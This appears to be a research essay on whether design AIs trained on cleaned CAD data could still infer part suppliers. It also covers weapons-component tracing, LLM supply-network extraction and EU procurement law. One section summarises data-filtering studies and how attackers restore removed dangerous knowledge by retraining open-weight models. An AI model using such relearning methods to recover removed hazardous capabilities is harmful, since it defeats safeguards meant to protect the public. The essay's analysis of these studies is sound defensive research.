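Deduplication removes information about how common each part is. If a dataset has 10,000 M5×30 screws and ten M7×30 screws, a model trained on it can infer that the M5 is probably easier to buy. Deduplication leaves one of each, which removes that evidence. The rule for CADENA-Bench might also count an M5×30 and an M5×35 as the same part, in which case the list of standard lengths would be lost too.

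The catalog numbers can remain after all this. In the imaginary dataset from the audit, where copies of one McMaster-Carr screw made up 2,000 of the 10,000 files, deduplication would reduce the share of files that identify a seller from 21% to 1% but leave all 81 different catalog numbers in the data.

Evidence of a part's popularity can also remain in the parts that fit it. An M5 screw usually goes through a 5.5 mm hole, and the brackets with those holes are all different, so a program that removes duplicates keeps them. A model could learn much the same thing from the number of 5.5 mm holes as from the number of M5 screws. Deduplication therefore removes less information about which parts are readily available than it seems to, unless the developer also discards most of the brackets.

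### Putting envelopes in place of parts

A developer has to find standard parts before replacing them with envelopes, and the programs by Neb and colleagues and by Iwase are the right kind of tool for this. They rely on the same ability to recognize parts that makes deleting part names less effective. Recognition has to be very reliable, though. A program that missed 1.5% of a million standard parts would leave 15,000 behind, enough for a model to learn what an M5 screw looks like.

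The envelope also preserves dimensions that help identify the part. For a 6205 bearing, it is a plain ring measuring 25 × 52 × 15 mm. A reader can no longer tell whether the bearing contains balls or rollers, but can still look up the dimensions and recover the "205" in the part number. A vaguer envelope wouldn't help much, because the shaft is still 25 mm in diameter and the housing still has a 52 mm hole.

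This difficulty is common to machines because their parts have to fit one another. Companies sometimes share an assembly without the relations between its parts, to protect their design knowledge. Dai and colleagues describe methods that recover some of those relations by using the parts' positions and surfaces to work out where the parts touch and how they can move.

The developer could delete standard parts without replacing them. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) gives some idea of the result. It presents a system that plans how people should assemble a product, using a vision-language model to describe each part and its likely function from pictures. If the input lacks a screw, the system finds that the joint is unstable and suggests adding some kind of fastening, but it doesn't infer the screw. An AI trained on thousands of designs with nothing holding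 on the lids, brackets and motors might learn to draw them that way.

### What filtering did for language models

No one seems to have removed supplier content from a CAD dataset, trained a design AI on the result and then tested what information about suppliers the AI could still produce. The nearest evidence comes from language models whose developers left dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

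*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough test of removing a topic from training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues searched training documents for terms related to biological threats. Their strongest filter discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version ran some of these documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to score each answer separately, and their performance on other subjects did not measurably decline. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material.

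O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models still answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A design AI trained without supplier content could presumably use a supplier's catalog just as easily if given one. The researchers also tried adding false documents about biology, which gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes improved the models' scores on the dangerous topics. That is a reason to be cautious about replacing real sellers' names with invented ones instead of deleting them.

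Work from 2026 supports filtering but complicates the explanation of why it works. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, which repeatedly trains the model to make worse predictions on the unwanted text. With a billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained without the harmful samples carries no information about those samples, but that safe data can still support the harmful task. It also finds that the relearning speed of the *Deep Ignorance* models depends partly on how their weights are scaled, so slow relearning doesn't measure missing knowledge alone.

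Commercial developers have published less. According to *Deep Ignorance*, some leading companies had mentioned by 2025 filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results.

Supplier information should be fairly easy to withhold from a model, because nobody can deduce from mechanics, or from anything else in a clean design, that AB-1047 is an Aldous and Brown catalog number. A model trained without a seller's catalog should not learn what the catalog contains.

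Supplier content may be hard to find in training data. Sellers' names are scattered through product pages, forums, manuals and drawings, whereas texts about dangerous viruses share a vocabulary and make up a small part of the web. A filter would need a list of the sellers and would produce the same false matches as the audit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Supplier knowledge is a body of facts rather than a behaviour, but a developer can't remove it as a single domain.

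The language-model results also don't cover shapes, and a text filter can't remove a 37 mm hole spacing or a 52 mm bore. But most of these studies tested whether an outsider could retrain a model after its release, so the problem is easier for a developer who keeps a design AI's weights private. The implementer can still reintroduce supplier content by pasting in a catalog.

### What random shapes cost

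Training only on generated shapes avoids all of these leaks, provided the generator contains no sizes chosen by people. But Iwase's generated images included thousands of bolts, screws and nuts because Iwase had written those categories into the generator.

CADENA gives a rough idea of how much performance a model loses when it is trained without real shapes. The model rebuilds a part's surface as an editable CAD program, one operation at a time. Kabisov and colleagues first trained it on parts from a rule-based generator and then on about 4,000 real shapes. It scored 57.8 out of 100 on CADENA-Bench after the first stage and 67.0 after the second. The score rose from 51.9 to 63.4 for springs and fasteners, but only from 70.8 to 73.0 for shafts and bushings, which are mostly simple round shapes. The second stage also switched from imitation to reinforcement learning, so the real shapes account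 for only part of the improvement.

Training on generated parts gave a respectable score of 57.8, compared with 54.8 for the best earlier system. But this was a lenient version of the strictest option, because the generator could draw gears and springs and the underlying model had already learned from ordinary text and images. Copying a shape is also easier than designing one, because the target supplies all the dimensions.

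A designer has to choose the dimensions, and here an AI that had seen only random shapes would do badly. Suppose it picks a screw diameter between 4.0 and 12.0 mm, to the nearest tenth, with no preference for round numbers. Only six of the 81 possibilities are first-choice threads, so the chance of landing on one is

6/81 ≈ 7%.

For three independently chosen screws, the chance that all of them are first-choice sizes is about 0.04%.

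A conventional program could round each diameter up to the next standard thread, but then the screws no longer fit the parts around them. If the AI drew a 5.3 mm screw in a recess 9 mm wide, rounding up gives an M6, whose 10 mm head is too wide for the recess. Someone has to widen the recess, check that the wall beside it is still thick enough, and perhaps move the neighboring part.

The cost of using a nonstandard size depends on the part. A workshop can turn a 23.7 mm shaft for about the same price as a 25 mm one, but no ordinary bearing fits it, and a custom bearing may cost more than the rest of the machine. A panel 25 inches wide works well but, as in the earlier example, needs 2.7 times as much sheet as one 24 inches wide. Most of the designs would work mechanically but make little sense to order.

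The developer could fix much of this by giving the AI a table of standard thread, bearing and sheet sizes at the start of a job. The open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a model can use facts it never learned in training, and the table needn't name any suppliers.

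## Working back from parts and text to a supply network

A supply network is the set of firms that buy from and sell to one another. Knowing who makes each part of a machine reveals only some of this network, because a part may pass through several traders before anyone installs it. Investigators in Ukraine try to trace these routes from the wreckage of missiles and drones, and economists try to trace them from company websites. Both have more evidence than an AI that sees only drawings, so such an AI would probably get stuck where they do.

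### Markings in the wreckage

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, sends teams to examine missiles and drones that have come down in Ukraine. They photograph the parts they can reach and enter the markings in a database. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (CAR and David Hayes, 2025) presents the results up to April 2025, by which time the teams had recorded well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Many were ordinary electronics such as voltage regulators and amplifiers.

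Most of these parts, like some screws, carry a maker's mark. In 20 Iranian Shahed 136 drones and Russian versions of them, the teams recorded nearly 2,000 components and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies in 13 countries other than Russia or Iran.

CAR's whole sample includes about 300 manufacturers. If each were equally likely, reading a mark would give log2(300), or about 8.2 bits, of information about the brand. The true figure is lower because the shares are uneven. The 56 American firms make up less than a fifth of the manufacturers, but American-owned brands account for a third of the components in the Russian weapons.

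The company named on a part didn't always make it, though. Many chip companies design their chips but pay factories in other countries to produce them. Some of the chips in the wreckage were also counterfeit, which the companies named on them confirmed to CAR.

Many component markings include a date. In a Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023. This suggests Russian chips were replacing foreign ones in that missile, although foreign chips may also have taken longer to arrive.

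Parts can also connect weapons to each other. In September 2022, Conflict Armament Research reported that the Russian defence industry used identical sets of components in different missiles. An investigator who finds the same set of chips in two missiles can suspect a common electronics supplier before identifying it.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, runs a public database of the foreign parts it finds in weapons. In June 2025, *Components in the aggressor's weapon* (2025) listed 4,876 components in 170 weapons. By 13 November 2026, *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 components in 214 weapons. The average stayed at about 29 or 30 components per weapon, so the database grew mainly because GUR added more weapons.

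DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that an entry gives each part's maker and country, with links to companies involved in buying it. The jet-powered Geran-3 drone had 45 foreign parts, roughly half of them American, eight Chinese and seven Swiss. In October 2026, GUR published a similar list for the Kometa, a satellite navigation system that resists jamming. According to Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026), more than three-quarters of the listed parts were American.

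The database reverses an availability table by starting from the product and listing the firms. Its list of manufacturers includes FAG, Bosch and GigaDevice, which also appear in ordinary designs. It also includes "International standard" and "Electrostatic sensitive device", a warning that chip companies print on packaging. Perhaps the cataloguers entered these when they couldn't find a legible brand on a part. Even good markings can be hard to read. The German broadcaster DW reports that the model and batch numbers on transistors from Infineon, a German chipmaker, are visible only under a microscope.

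### From a European factory to a North Korean missile

In 2024, CAR examined the navigation electronics of three North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine, one in March and two in September. It identified two of the components as products of one EU firm, which it calls European company A. Identifying the maker didn't show how the components had reached North Korea.

CAR then worked with the company to trace the sales. The company had legally exported the components in several consignments to a distributor in Hong Kong. It made one component in November 2017 and shipped it in December, and made the other in March 2021 and shipped it in April.

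The reported customers for the components in the March missile were three wholesalers in China. One of them had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009. Another was also a customer for the components in the September missiles. CAR does not identify anyone who held the parts between the Chinese firms and the North Korean factory that built the missile.

Studying the components would not have revealed the distributor, because a factory marks a part before it knows where the part will end up. Like AB-1047, a batch number is a key to a table, in this case the maker's sales ledger. Suppose a company sells relays to 64 distributors and sent one batch to only four of them. The batch number then gives someone with the ledger log2(64/4) = 4 bits of information about the distributor, and gives anyone else 0 bits. Tracing the part further requires the distributor's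 ledger, and then the wholesaler's.

When a manufacturer's records exist, they can show where a part was sent. CAR found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone that came down in Ukraine. United Nations experts had seen the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that the components belonged to one production batch, which it had sent to a company in Hong Kong in 2017. The supposed end user was a Chinese electronics firm.

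CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests of this kind between February 2022 and April 2025. Many of the trails led from different manufacturers to the same few large distributors. Some manufacturers couldn't help much. One European company, whose relay CAR had found in a North Korean missile, said it mass-produces the part without serial numbers, sells it through several distributors and can't trace later sales, including those online.

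Customs records can fill some of the gaps. Records reviewed by the Kyiv Independent show Western chips reaching Russia through a large network of traders, most of them registered in China and Hong Kong. One Moscow company bought Texas Instruments-branded chips through a distributor in Shenzhen. The Insider used customs data to find large shipments of navigation antennas from China to Yelabuga, a Russian town where factories build drones. One Chinese manufacturer, Harxon, shipped over 300 kilograms of antennas worth more than $1 million.

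A drawing contains less of this history than the wreckage does, because the designer lists the parts before anyone buys them. An AI that read the complete drawings for all these missiles could learn which brands of chip the designers preferred, but it couldn't learn about the distributor in Hong Kong.

### Reading company websites

Companies sometimes announce who they buy from and sell to, and language models can collect these announcements on a large scale. *Supply Chain Network Extraction and Entity Classification Leveraging Large Language Models* (Liu and Meidani, 2024) used an early and fairly crude method. It had models list the civil engineering firms in news articles and then linked any two firms that appeared in the same article, so it would also link two competitors bidding for the same bridge.

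In *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Generative AI*, Zheng and Brintrup (2024) point out that a language model may give a made-up answer if asked directly whether the parts maker Aisin supplies Jaguar Land Rover. They use a language model only to turn descriptions of firms and products into lists of numbers. A second model then learns from known supply relationships to predict missing ones.

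In May 2026, Köse, Diem and colleagues published *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, which uses text from companies' own websites. They began with 21,245 semiconductor companies from a business database, of which 8,538 had their own websites. They collected copies of those sites from 2015 to 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept pages that linked to another company in the group and contained a word such as "supply", "vendor" or "partner". They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to extract any relationship between the two firms, and its direction, from each page. The resulting network has over 1,300 firms.

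Köse and colleagues checked the model against pages that people had labelled. For classifying a relationship as supply, partnership or ownership, precision (the share of the model's answers that were right) was 0.92, and recall (the share of the right answers that it found) was 0.65. For the simpler question of whether a page described a relationship at all, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.70. They had told the model to report nothing when the text was ambiguous, so it missed many relationships but seldom reported a false one.

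The network contains less than 65% of the industry's supply links, even though its recall is 0.65, because most links never appear on a web page. The comparison with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, gives a better idea of how many are missing. Among the 493 companies that appear in both sources, Köse and colleagues found 1,692 supply links and S&P had 3,031. Only 380 links were in both, though that is 2.3 times as many as chance would produce. The two sources clearly cover the same industry, but each lacks most of the other's links.

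Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. S&P had 380 of the 1,692 links from the websites, or about 22%. If it also had about 22% of all the links between these companies, the total would be

3,031 × 1,692 / 380 ≈ 13,500.

The estimate is rough because both sources probably favour well-known relationships, which makes it too low, while false links in the web network make it too high. Köse and colleagues' other evidence also points to a large gap. Tax records from some countries show an average of 30 to 50 connections per firm, whereas the researchers' full supply network has about 3.4 links per firm. The archive also lacked the website of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, so the researchers collected its press releases separately.

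The other study from May 2026 covers far more companies but uses much less text about each. Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, ran web searches on 130,685 Chinese firms, using phrases such as "major suppliers" and "key customers". They gave a language model, Qwen3-Next, only the short summaries that the search engine displays under each result. In a trial with 100 firms, using the full pages produced about 20 times as many relationships but required 251 times as much text.

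For listed companies, the network has 7.2 times as many firms and 9.3 times as many relationships as CSMAR, a database of official disclosures. CSMAR is easy to exceed in size because Chinese companies typically disclose only their top five suppliers and top five customers. The best-connected firm in CSMAR, State Grid, has 29 connections, while Huawei has 1,610 in the new network.

These are measures of coverage. Fukada and Mizuno give no precision or recall, but they do grade their sources. Of the 722,115 relationships in the full network, 38% have support from a company's own site, an official source or a trusted financial news site. The rest depend on weaker sources, including forums and sites of unknown quality. Some firms also appear more than once under different names. The network is probably a good list of leads, but it does not establish that each relationship exists.

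Both studies used text about companies rather than engineering designs. A sentence on a supplier's website may state a supply relationship outright, so the language model only has to recognize it, whereas a CAD file for a bracket contains no such sentence. Because the studies used public web pages, they suggest that a general-purpose language model's training data already includes descriptions of thousands of supply relationships.

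### City 50337

Even if no document in the training data states a fact, a model may be able to work it out from many documents that each contain a small clue. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance or direction from known cities. One statement might be that City 50337 is about 16,900 km from Sydney.

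All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from City 50337, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a close neighbour. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so they wouldn't match any the model had memorized. No training example said or asked what City 50337 was.

When asked afterwards to identify City 50337, ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the right city 56% of the time on average, without step-by-step reasoning. They could also use the answer. When asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning essentially failed.

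This works partly because distances are very informative. Suppose a distance of 16,900 km from Sydney is accurate to within 300 km. The places that fit form a ring covering about 2.2% of the Earth's surface, so the statement carries

log2(1/0.022) ≈ 5.5 bits

of information about the location. Rings around two or three more cities, if they are well spread out, will leave one small region. The model already knew that Paris is there.

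The models did less well on other tasks. When they saw only the inputs and outputs of a hidden function, they could usually write down a simple one, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. In another task, each training example came from one of two functions, and the data didn't identify the functions or indicate that there were two. The models identified the pair more often than chance, but performed poorly overall.

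Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, where the clues would be more scattered and the facts more complex. That judgement is now old, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in their tests, so 56% is probably a low estimate for this task today, though it doesn't measure how well models would do with parts.

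### Hinges instead of distances

The nearest equivalent for parts would replace the city with a company. Researchers would choose a real hinge maker, call it Maker 50337, and fine-tune a general-purpose model on the dimensions of its hinges. Then they would ask the model which company Maker 50337 is.

This could well work if the model had read the hinge maker's catalog during its original training. In the earlier hinge example, two dimensions narrowed 64 possible makers to two, so one more unusual dimension might identify the maker. It wouldn't work for a maker of standard screws, because they don't distinguish their makers the way a set of distances distinguishes a city. If all 64 firms make an identical M5×30, even 5,000 statements that Maker 50337 makes one give 0 bits of information about which firm it is.

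Cleaned design files are even harder, because they have no label such as "Maker 50337" that connects one company's parts. The model would have to infer that certain hinges come from the same company. This makes the task with two unnamed functions, on which the models did poorly, a closer comparison than the task with cities.

A model trained only on cleaned designs also faces a limit that no amount of skill can overcome. Suppose it has worked out that a group of hinges comes from one company, which is either Aldous and Brown or a rival. Since the designs contain no names, they would look the same if the two firms exchanged names:

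P(designs | Aldous and Brown) = P(designs | rival).

By Bayes' rule, the designs then can't make either name more likely than it was before. The model may learn from them that the company exists and what it makes, but it can only learn the name from another source, such as the catalogs in a general-purpose model's training data.

An experiment could measure how much each kind of model learns. Researchers would collect assemblies that still have their catalog numbers and use those numbers to make an answer key listing each part's maker and seller. They would then delete every company name, catalog number and link from the designs. Using the edited designs, they would train one model from scratch and fine-tune a general-purpose model. They would give both models three tests.

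The first test is whether the model groups parts by maker. It would be given a hinge and two others of about the same size, and would have to pick the one made by the same company as the first. All three have to be the same type of part, or the model could score well just by matching part types, since a firm that makes one bearing probably makes others.

The second test is whether the model can predict which parts are sold together. The correct answers would come from distributors' catalogs or, better, from real orders. Parts often appear together because they fit, as an M5 screw and an M5 washer do, so the wrong answers should fit equally well. For example, if a hinge takes either of two screws, the model would have to pick the one that the hinge's distributor sells.

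In the third test, the model would name the maker of a part from a list of 64 companies. The researchers could score it by the probability p that it gives to the correct company, using

log2(64p) bits,

averaged over all the questions. A model that gives every company the same probability scores 0, and one that always gives the right company a probability of one in eight scores 3. The general-purpose model should also take the test before fine-tuning, since it may recognize some hinges already. Only the improvement would come from the designs.

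The table gives the results one might expect. They are guesses based on the arguments above.

| Test | Chance | Trained only on cleaned designs | General-purpose model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hinge from the same maker | 50% | Somewhat above chance | Above chance |
| Find the screw from the same seller | 50% | Close to chance | Slightly above chance |
| Name the hinge's maker | 1.6% | Chance | Well above chance for distinctive hinges |
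| Name the M5 screw's maker | 1.6% | Chance | Close to chance |

The model trained from scratch is a check on the cleaning. If it names companies correctly more often than chance, some names must have survived in the files. With 640 questions, guessing would give about 10 correct answers, and rarely as many as 20.

None of the studies above includes this experiment. Treutlein and colleagues used no engineering data, and the researchers who reconstructed supply networks used no designs. Meltzer and colleagues' test on the ABC dataset resembles the second test because a small language model had to pick the part missing from a document, but the model used the part names that this experiment would delete.

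A few thousand hinges from suppliers' CAD libraries would be enough for a first attempt at the naming test, and the researchers could add standard screws as a control. If a fine-tuned model couldn't identify the makers of distinctive hinges in this test, there would be little reason to expect it to identify them from a messy collection of whole machines.

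## Public tenders that may not name a supplier

A public body buying a pump or a pipeline has to describe it well enough for unfamiliar suppliers to bid, and in Europe it usually can't do that by naming a particular maker. The European Community adopted this rule for public building works in 1971, in Directive 71/305. A buyer could mention a make, trademark or type only if the subject of the contract justified it or if no other description was precise enough, and in the second case had to add the words "or equivalent". Engineers have therefore been trying to write supplier-neutral descriptions for half a century, and rival firms have had good reason to check them.

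### One certificate in Dundalk

In March 1986 the council of Dundalk, Ireland, invited bids for a water main from the River Fane to a treatment plant and on into the town. Clause 4.29 of the specification required any asbestos cement pipes to have a certificate of compliance with Irish Standard 188:1975 (IS 188). The European Commission's *Jurisprudence of the European Court of Justice* (1991) contains the court papers on the dispute that followed.

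An Irish contractor, P.J. Walls, submitted three bids, all with 700 mm pipes. Two used asbestos cement pipes, one from Tegral Pipes of Drogheda and the other from Uralita, a Spanish company. The third used iron pipes from a British firm. The Uralita bid was the cheapest, entirely because of the price of the pipes. In June the council's consulting engineers told Walls that there was no point in coming to an interview without proof that the pipe supplier had the Irish certification, which Uralita didn't have.

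Only two firms were certified. Tegral could put the Irish mark on pipes of every size, but Toschi, a German firm, could put it only on 250 mm pipes of one pressure class. If 64 firms made asbestos cement pressure pipes, requiring the certificate would leave two, which gives log2(64/2) = 5 bits of information about the supplier. Requiring 700 mm pipes would leave only Tegral, for a total of 6 bits. Only a reader who had the list of certified firms could identify the supplier from the clause as precisely as from a catalog number.

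The Irish standard did differ from the international one, ISO 160, although an annex to IS 188 described the two as broadly similar. Under ISO 160, a pipe's nominal diameter is its inside diameter. IS 188 fixed the outside diameter and left the inside to the maker. Uralita applied for Irish certification in September 1986 and sent an inspection company's report that its pipes met ISO 160 and had the strength that IS 188 required. The Irish standards authority refused, because the outside diameters at the pipe ends were wrong by more than the permitted millimetre:

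| Pressure class | IS 188 (mm) | Uralita (mm) | Difference (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 761 | 769 | 8 |
| 20 | 780 | 790 | 10 |
| 25 | 801 | 822 | 21 |

Uralita could have made pipes to the Irish dimensions, but it lacked the right tooling, and the pipes would have been thicker than necessary and less competitive in price.

The inside diameters differed too. The Irish government put the bore of a pipe made to IS 188 at 687 mm and said that Uralita's 700 mm pipe would carry 5% more water. For a given loss of pressure, flow rises roughly as the diameter to the power 2.63, and

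(700/687)^2.63 ≈ 1.05,

so the figure is about right. The two sides disagreed about whether the extra flow was a good thing. The Commission expected it to save energy. Ireland called it a disadvantage, because a court order limited how much water the town could take from the river.

### Two rulings, eighteen months apart

Walls and Uralita complained to the European Commission, which sued Ireland in February 1987. The Commission also asked the Court of Justice to stop the council from awarding the contract until the case was over. The court's president froze the award on 16 February to allow time to hear both sides, then lifted the freeze on 13 March.

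The Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1987) gives the reasons for lifting it. The president accepted that the Commission had an arguable case. It was normal for a buyer to require a technical standard, even a national one, but the buyer could not use it to exclude, without examination, a bid based on another standard with equivalent guarantees. However, the 30,000 people of Dundalk had lived for years with water shortages and rationing, and the shortages created fire and health hazards. Work on the main had to start by June 1987 if the whole scheme was to finish by 1990. The president decided that the town's need for water outweighed the harm to the Commission's case, and added that he might have decided differently if the contract had been less urgent.

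Other parts of the scheme went ahead while the main case continued. *Dundalk Water Supply Augmentation Scheme* (Oireachtas, 1988), a written answer in the Irish parliament, reports that builders started on the next contract in January 1988.

The court gave its final judgment on 22 September 1988. Ireland won on the directive, which did not cover contracts awarded by water services, even though Ireland had advertised the contract as if the directive applied. But the court held that clause 4.29 broke Article 30 of the Community's founding treaty, which prohibited barriers to imports between member states. Firms with equivalent pipes might not bother to bid, and since only Tegral had certification for pipes of the required type, the clause reserved the supply for Irish industry.

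Ireland argued that new pipes had to suit the existing network. The court answered that the Commission was objecting to the authorities' refusal to find out whether an uncertified maker's pipes met the technical requirements, not to the requirements themselves. If "or equivalent" had followed the number of the Irish standard, the council could have checked the pipes without excluding anyone in advance. Ireland had admitted that nobody examined Uralita's pipes before or after the bid was rejected.

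The court never decided whether the Spanish pipes would have worked in Dundalk. The case therefore establishes that a standard can identify one firm, but it does not establish that the council would have chosen a different pipe if the clause had been neutral.

The certificate eventually became useless for deciding what to buy. The Oireachtas (2005) was told that Irish authorities had used IS 188 pipes in new water mains for more than 30 years but had since stopped using asbestos cement in new mains.

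### Clay, concrete or plastic

The current European rules are in Article 42 of Directive 2014/24/EU. The leading case on them, also about pipes, involved Fluvius, which runs sewers in Flanders. Fluvius required clay pipes for sewage and concrete pipes for rainwater, and allowed other materials only in special technical circumstances. DYKA, which makes plastic pipes, asked Fluvius in 2020 to admit plastic, and later to explain why it wouldn't. Fluvius replied that it didn't have to give further reasons. DYKA sued in Ghent, and the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice what Article 42 means.

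The answer came on 16 January 2025, in the Court of Justice's *DYKA Plastics NV gegen Fluvius System Operator CV* (2025). Article 42(3) gives buyers four ways to write a technical specification:

- describe the performance or function they need
- cite standards, adding "or equivalent" to each
- describe the function, and cite a standard as a way to show that a product fulfils it
- use standards for some features and functions for others

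The court held that this list is complete, apart from mandatory national rules and the cases that Article 42(4) allows. No method ranks above the others, though the directive's preamble recommends functional descriptions as usually the best way to let everyone compete.

"Clay" doesn't fit any of the four. The court held that a material is not itself a performance or functional requirement, even if it helps a pipe do its job. Article 42(4) prohibits references to a particular make, source, process, trademark, patent, type or production if they favour or exclude certain firms or products. In a trade where products differ by material, naming a material is such a reference because it excludes firms that use another.

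The Ghent court asked whether it mattered that several competing firms make clay pipes, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-424/23, DYKA Plastics* (2023). The number of competing firms turned out not to matter. If 16 of 64 pipe makers offer clay, the requirement carries only log2(64/16) = 2 bits and does not identify a supplier, but it still excludes the other 48. European law is therefore stricter than a rule against single-source parts would be.

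A lawful specification can still carry more than 0 bits of information about the supplier. Suppose a sewer runs under a road and only 16 of the 64 makers have pipes that can bear the weight of lorries. A requirement to bear that weight carries 2 bits, and it is lawful if the buyer really needs it. Lawfulness depends on whether the job or the buyer's choice of product excludes the other 48 makers.

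Article 42(4) has two exceptions. A buyer who can't describe the purchase precisely and intelligibly by the four methods may name a make or type, but must add "or equivalent". A buyer may leave those words out only if the need for that product follows inevitably from the subject of the contract. The court's examples were a material needed to give a structure a certain look or to blend it in with its surroundings, and a functional requirement that only one material can meet.

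Fluvius told the court that it had not added "or equivalent". If so, it can rely only on the exception for inevitable choices, and the Ghent court has to decide whether requiring clay and concrete qualifies. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a breach of these rules automatically breaches the duty to give bidders equal access, so an unjustified material requirement is unlawful in itself.

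The same rules would affect the part codes in a machine that a public body wants built. The buyer could specify a screw as "ISO 4762 M5×30 8.8 or equivalent", since the rules allow citing standards. SKF's seal suffix in a bearing code isn't from a standard, so a careful buyer would describe the seals in words and cite the bearing standards, again with "or equivalent".

### A robot that fits the room

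A newer judgment, the Court of Justice's *Sof Medica S.A. gegen Spitalul Clinic Judeţean de Urgenţă Cluj-Napoca* (2026), applied Article 42 to disputed requirements about how a product was built. In February 2024 a hospital in Cluj, Romania, asked for bids to supply a surgical robot. The robot had to be mobile and modular, with at least four modules carrying independent arms, and had to fit into the operating block without special arrangements, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Court clarifies technical specification rules* (2026). Sof Medica argued that this specification excluded its robots, which were built as a single unit. The hospital replied that its operating theatres were the wrong size and layout for such a machine.

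On 16 April 2026 the court expressed doubts about the requirements for modularity, weight, footprint and the arrangement of the arms, because they seemed to refer to a type of product, much as "clay" does. The Romanian court has to decide whether these requirements follow inevitably from what the hospital was buying. If they don't, the hospital should have added "or equivalent".

The hospital could have stated its problem instead of a solution, by giving the size of the theatre and its doors and the operations the robot must perform. A single-unit robot that fit could then have competed. A list of the preferred robot's features can identify its maker, much as a hinge's hole spacing can. An AI writing functional specifications could make the same mistake if it started from a product it knew and then removed the name.

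Under the court's ruling, buyers must write their requirements clearly but don't have to publish the reasons for each one. De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice confirms and clarifies the principles*, a law firm's commentary, advises buyers to record those reasons internally before the tender, because a specification becomes harder to defend the more closely it resembles one product.

### Brand name or equal

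American federal agencies have long used "brand name or equal" purchases, in which the agency names a product without requiring it and lists its salient characteristics, the features that a substitute must share. For the sealed bearing, the request might be "SKF 6205-2RS1/C3 or equal", followed by the bore, outside diameter, width, type of seal, clearance and minimum load rating. A firm that offers a substitute must identify it and send literature showing that it has those features.

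The list of characteristics matters more than the word "equal". If the agency includes the exact limiting speed from SKF's data sheet, it may exclude every rival over a speed the machine doesn't need. If it leaves out the clearance, a bidder may offer a bearing that seizes when the machine gets hot.

American law gives agencies more freedom than Article 42 in how they describe their needs. The procurement statute allows them to specify a function, a level of performance or a design, depending on what they need and what the market offers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains the detailed rules, traditionally preferred performance specifications but accepted "brand name or equal" where it was useful. Agencies had to justify in writing any requirement for one brand with no substitutes. In 2025 the government began to replace much of the regulation with shorter text, and agencies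 started using it before the formal rulemaking was complete.

The armed forces made a more sweeping change. For decades they had bought equipment to military specifications, many of which prescribed materials, dimensions and manufacturing steps. In June 1994 the defense secretary, William Perry, ordered them to use performance specifications instead. Where that wasn't practical, they were to use civilian standards. They could use a detailed military specification only as a last resort, and they needed a waiver to do so. Perry hoped the military could then buy more from ordinary commercial factories, which had no reason to follow its methods.

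Since the Pentagon dropped the waiver requirement in 2005, program managers have been able to cite military specifications they judge suitable. A specification's prefix still shows whether it sets out performance (MIL-PRF) or design details (MIL-DTL).

A detailed specification can, however, leave the buyer with more suppliers than a functional one. MIL-DTL-38999 covers round electrical connectors for aircraft and other equipment, and fixes their dimensions so that a plug from one maker fits a socket from another. Several firms make them. If the military specified only the current and the vibration that a connector must withstand, each firm could offer its own shape, and whoever supplied the first sockets would also get the orders for plugs. The standard dimensions of the M5 screw likewise let buyers choose between makers.

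A performance specification can also point to a single supplier, as in the Dundalk case. For many military parts, a maker has to pass tests and get onto a qualified products list before it can win an order. If only one firm has passed the tests, even a neutral specification identifies that firm to anyone who has the list.

### What neutrality asks of the buyer

Dundalk's engineers had practical reasons to want a certificate. "IS 188" stood for pages of dimensions, tolerances and tests, and a certificate meant that someone else had already checked the factory. Without it, they would have had to list everything they wanted from the pipes, including some things that came up only after the dispute began. Pipe length was one of these. The council wanted 4-metre pipes because they were cheaper to repair, while Uralita's letters all referred to 6-metre pipes. Both standards allowed either length.

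The Irish government also argued that spare parts, fittings and handling for Uralita's pipes would cost considerably more than the bid saved. The Commission thought the spares would be cheaper. If the pipes saved £200,000 but the extra fittings and spares cost £250,000, the Spanish bid would be £50,000 worse, and the council could reject it on cost. But the council would have to ask for those costs in the tender and compare them, which is more work than checking for a certificate. The Commission argued that contractors could have allowed for such requirements in their bids if the specification had listed them.

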